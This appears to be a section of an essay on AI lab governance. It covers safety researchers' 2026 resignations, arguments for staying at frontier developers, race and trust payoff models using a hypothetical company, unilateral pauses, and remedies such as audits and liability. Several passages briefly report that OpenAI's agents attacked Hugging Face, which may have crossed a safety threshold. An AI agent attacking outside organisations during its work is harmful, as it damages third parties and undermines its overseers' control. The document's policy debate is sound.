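A researcher at Northgate has to decide whether to stay, and a legislator how to vote, long before anyone can settle why the chief executive cut the tests. Often they don't need to know. Outside testing, for example, would help whether he gave in to competition or had always thought six weeks of testing a nuisance. The explanation matters when it changes which action would work. Dismissing him might restore the six weeks of testing if he cut it because he disliked it, but if competition caused the cut, a new chief executive would face the same pressure.

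### Why researchers left in 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, which sounded like an accusation against the people in charge. But he told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere and that competition made trade-offs hard to avoid, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026). He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. If OpenAI's leaders had been the whole problem, changing companies should have solved it. However, he spent only four months at Anthropic, a short time to judge a company.

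Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, because employees must stay for six months before they can keep any, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for Anthropic. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right about the danger.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) blamed competition, which he thinks pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. "This is not about one particular company," he wrote. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he thought Anthropic had avoided anything as severe partly through luck. He described former colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they risked taking part in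 enormous harm if they carried on.

Benton moved to METR, the non-profit evaluator, because he thinks that proving independent checks are possible will change the companies' incentives. His choice follows from his explanation, since METR doesn't sell models and joining another developer would have put him back in the same competition.

In October, Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave AI companies. He accepts that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders and competitors, but writes that they haven't acted like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He also rejects each company's claim that only it would use powerful AI morally. His practical argument for leaving is that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. That argument doesn't depend on his distrust of the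 companies and their leaders.

Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work when he told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you". This gives researchers who leave another place to work, but it also makes him a rival employer.

Mikhail Samin's appeal to Anthropic's staff relies much more on distrust. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he told them to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics and to ask whether the company's actions fit the goals they think it has. He alleges that Anthropic's lobbyists tell officials little more about the risk of extinction than OpenAI's do. If he is right, staff who stay to influence their leaders are probably wasting their time, and a company with more honest leaders might be a good place to work. If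 Benton is right, staff may fully persuade their leaders and still see little change.

Nolan quotes Samuel Marks as saying that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which favours Benton's account. Someone who stays to warn such leaders would be telling them what they already believe. An insider would do more good by making caution easier, for example by finding a faster way to run a test that the company is tempted to skip.

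### The case for staying

In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Yair Halberstadt (2026) argues that refusing a safety job at a frontier developer slows nobody down. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at these companies, and whoever takes the job instead may not care about extinction. A worried employee can steer research towards methods that might work on superintelligence. They can also resign later, preferably with colleagues, and attract more attention than someone who never joined.

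Halberstadt advises people to announce their red lines before they start the job, which is good advice under either explanation. Setting the standard before they have a salary and friends at the company protects employees from their own motivated reasoning. Announcing it also lets outsiders check whether employees keep to it, which they can't do with Zac Hatfield-Dodds's private list of reasons to resign from Anthropic.

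The argument over these jobs is older than the 2026 resignations. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit with roots in effective altruism, listed jobs at frontier developers on its job board. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a discussion from 2024 or earlier, Remmelt Ellen objected that safety research helps companies turn models into products, and that a reputation for safety helps them recruit idealists and lobby politicians. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, but he found that some, such as IT support and prompt engineering, had little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had questioned.

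A staff member who signed as Benjamin replied that working for these companies could be the best career step for some readers, even in roles outside safety. He cited an article in which 80,000 Hours urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen doubted that people who clicked straight through to a vacancy had read it, and suggested placing a link to its advice on avoiding harm beside each advertisement. That would take almost no effort and would help readers whichever side is right.

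The article's case rested partly on the idea that a leading "but careful" AI project could do enormous good. Ellen asked whether 80,000 Hours thought this described DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The advice depends on leaders wanting to be careful and on the market letting them. Distrust of the leaders gives reason to doubt that they want to be careful, and Benton's account of competition gives reason to doubt that they could be if they did.

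Another participant in the discussion defended these jobs with an argument like Halberstadt's, and thought even work to make models more capable was probably worthwhile. Engineers may see dangers that a company hides from its safety team, and colleagues may find an engineer's worries harder to dismiss. Ellen answered that people should consider what would happen if 80,000 Hours and similar groups all stopped recommending these companies. One researcher's absence may change nothing, but if hundreds stayed away, a company might struggle to staff its safety team, and its reputation would suffer.

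Staff can also act together without leaving. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 employees among the signatories of the July letter on slowing AI development and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. Each signatory took less risk than a lone critic would have.

People in AI safety have their own reasons to advise staff to stay at frontier developers. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that money, status and jobs pull safety researchers towards cooperating with these developers instead of criticising them in public. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in AI safety, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, according to Douglas. Its former chief executive went to Anthropic, as did Joe Carlsmith, who had led one of its research teams. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to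 Anthropic*, disclosed that he had shown his announcement to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. The advice to stay may still be right, but these ties make its popularity weak evidence for it.

Coxon's case supports both sides of the argument. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after he resigned, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives increased it further. But HCAMag attributed the unusual weight of his post to support from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. The resignation might have had much less effect if everyone who agreed with Coxon had already left.

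Participants in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* discussed a middle course, in which employees refuse harmful work and wait for the company to dismiss them. One expected that most companies would sideline them instead, because firing someone over safety would create a martyr. *Why I left Google DeepMind* illustrates how little one determined insider may achieve. Its author campaigned for the company to stop serving certain federal agencies, then tried to prevent an unrestricted military contract, and resigned after nearly everyone he approached declined to act.

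### How distrust blocks an agreement

A company deciding whether to stop alone faces the same question on a larger scale. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the view that worried companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what others do. He calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and fears that it would hand the lead to developers who care less about safety. He wants a global pause but thinks the world needs a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, pause together just before superintelligence, and use their lead to make it safe.

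In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that any side can reason this way. He reduces Plan C to the claim that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. He compares this with the openly nationalist case for American dominance and finds that the two recommend almost the same actions. A Chinese developer applying the same reasoning would have to speed up too.

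In a reply to Buterin, Alexander compared stopping alone to surrendering in a war, saying that he hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this and offers a different comparison. In it, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would hardly reward the citizens. The comparisons differ over whether the supposedly better side adds to the danger. A careful developer's superintelligence might kill everyone, which Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to do.

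They also leave open why the rival is careless, as two cases in the race model from *Racing to the Precipice* show. Suppose again that Northgate leads by 0.2. In the first case, the rival has an enmity of 0.8 and cuts corners only as much as it must to win. In the second, the rival would choose a safety level of 0.3 whatever Northgate did, and Northgate has no enmity.

| Why the rival is careless | Chance of disaster if Northgate races | Chance if Northgate binds itself to total safety |
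|---|---|---|
| It wants to beat Northgate | 75% | About 20% |
| It would be careless without any competition | About 50% | 70% |

In the first case, the rival raises its safety level from almost nothing to just under 0.8, because Northgate's restraint lets it do so and still win. In the second, Northgate's restraint only puts a reckless company in charge. Supporters of stopping unilaterally therefore have more reason for hope if the rival is careless because of competition, while Alexander's fear is more justified if the cause is its leaders' character. Real rivals probably fall between the two.

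An agreement could avoid that gamble, but a belief in the other side's bad intent can prevent one. Return to Katja Grace's invented payoffs for a 50 percent chance of doom. Northgate gets 0 if both companies hold back, −1 if it builds alone, −6 if both build, and −10 if it holds back while the rival builds. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps its promise to hold back. Northgate should keep its own promise only if

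−10(1 − *p*) > −6(1 − *p*) − *p*,

which means that *p* has to be above 80 percent. If Northgate thinks its rival's leaders are decent people under pressure, it might put *p* at 85 percent and hold back. If it thinks they are liars, it might put *p* at 40 percent and build. The rival could then treat Northgate's decision as proof that Northgate had never meant to keep the agreement.

Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival nine times out of ten, early enough for Northgate to resume on equal terms. When they did, Northgate would lose 6 instead of 10, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above about 29 percent. It could then sign an agreement even with a rival it thinks will probably cheat. The prospect of getting caught might also make the rival less likely to try.

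Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a developer stop its frontier training runs, or all its capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. The developer would resume if others didn't follow, which limits what it can lose by trusting them. Irving concedes that it would have to judge whether others had followed from ambiguous evidence, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. He would also let each company define its own pause at first, so that it could fit the pause to its existing teams. That makes the pause easier to begin but harder for a rival to check.

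Some terms require much less trust than others. Large training runs use many chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors with access to data centres could look for forbidden runs, although they might miss hidden sites or smaller runs. Outside testers could give every company's finished models the same tests. But nobody can verify a promise about what a company will do with its lead. Plan C, Alexander's fallback, depends on such a promise, so it requires more trust than the other terms, from companies that have little reason to give it.

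Even honest companies might not be able to sign a joint agreement to restrain themselves. Benton points out that they could currently face liability under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, so they would first need legal protection from a government.

### Which remedies work under both explanations

Remedies aimed at incentives change what a company gains or loses by acting carelessly, while those aimed at individuals change who makes decisions or what the decision-makers can hide.

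| Remedy | If leaders mean well but face pressure | If leaders deceive people |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Makes caution pay when the company could survive the claim | Does the same, if victims can prove what happened |
| Common safety rules | Spare the careful company a disadvantage | Do little unless outsiders check compliance |
| Independent audits | Correct biased judgements | Expose false claims, if auditors choose what they examine |
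| Removing a leader | Gives a successor the same pressures | Helps if the successor is more honest |
| Duty to report incidents | Warns the public and other companies | Can fail if leaders leave incidents out |
| Whistleblower protection | Brings out dangers that managers have learned to ignore | Brings out what leaders hide |

Liability works best for accidents of moderate size. Suppose Northgate's next model has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, which the company would have to pay for. Five more weeks of tests would cost $2 billion and halve that chance. The tests would reduce the expected damages by $2.5 billion, so even a chief executive who cared only about money would run them. A $20 trillion disaster would bankrupt the company whether or not the law made it liable, so liability would add almost nothing to its reasons for caution.

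Audits matter most where a company currently decides for itself whether it has crossed its own safety thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the attack on Hugging Face, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which its own policy requires a pause. OpenAI said that the research prototype involved was never meant for release and that it had deactivated the model. When the article appeared in late July, the company hadn't confirmed whether the incident met the threshold. An honest company in that position has a strong reason to underestimate the danger and a dishonest one can deny it, so giving the decision to outsiders would deal with both problems.

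The public demands Benton proposes don't depend on anyone's honesty, as long as someone enforces them. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. He also wants stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, minimum standards for safety policies, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. He puts disclosure early because he doubts politicians will restrain an industry whose most advanced work they can't see. Whistleblower protection would make the reports more reliable, since a company risks more by leaving something out if its engineers are free to contradict it. But the staff who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 noted that existing protections mostly cover illegal acts, so a new law would also have to cover serious dangers that are legal.

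Samin's 2025 essay called Anthropic untrustworthy "unless its governance changes", which makes the company's rules as important as its leaders' characters. Anthropic's defenders could agree that the rules matter this much without accepting his verdict. Good leaders can retire, lose a vote or persuade themselves of something convenient, so a safeguard that depends on their honesty and judgment could fail without any bad intent. Independent directors with real power would help, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that formal authority isn't enough when investors can withdraw their support and employees can quit.

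Regulators may not act soon. In September 2026 the Trump administration won unanimous support from the G20 group of large economies for guidelines that favour lighter regulation of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, even though the companies ask for it. That strengthens the case for measures that companies can start themselves, such as giving outside evaluators access, but a company can withdraw that access whenever it becomes inconvenient.

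### Blame and replacement

The departures of 2026 suggest that explanations based on incentives can still hold individuals responsible, though Experimental History and other critics worry that they let individuals off. Benton gave one of the insider accounts that most emphasised pressure, but he also called AI a "technology that we are choosing to build", and he left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. A race could be such a reason, but those who rely on it should have to show that their work makes the outcome safer. Mowshowitz still thinks Alexander's strongest point is his insistence on preparing for a failed pause.

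The law can also hold people responsible while changing their incentives. A regulator could require Northgate's chief executive to sign a statement that each model had passed its full tests, with personal penalties if he knew it was false. He would have less competitive reason to skip the tests, because his rivals would have to sign the same statement. Investigators could also compare the dated public statement with the company's internal records.

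The opposite objection, that new leaders will inherit the old pressures, is stronger. If Northgate faces the rival that mainly wants to beat it, replacing its chief executive with a completely unselfish one would leave the chance of disaster at 75 percent. That chance would fall to about 20 percent only if the new leader could bind Northgate to total safety, because the rival would then know it could take more care and still win. A board that wants a more careful company may therefore need to change what its chief executive can promise as well as who holds the job. Emmett Shear's three days in charge of OpenAI suggest that a cautious chief executive can do little without the support of staff and investors.
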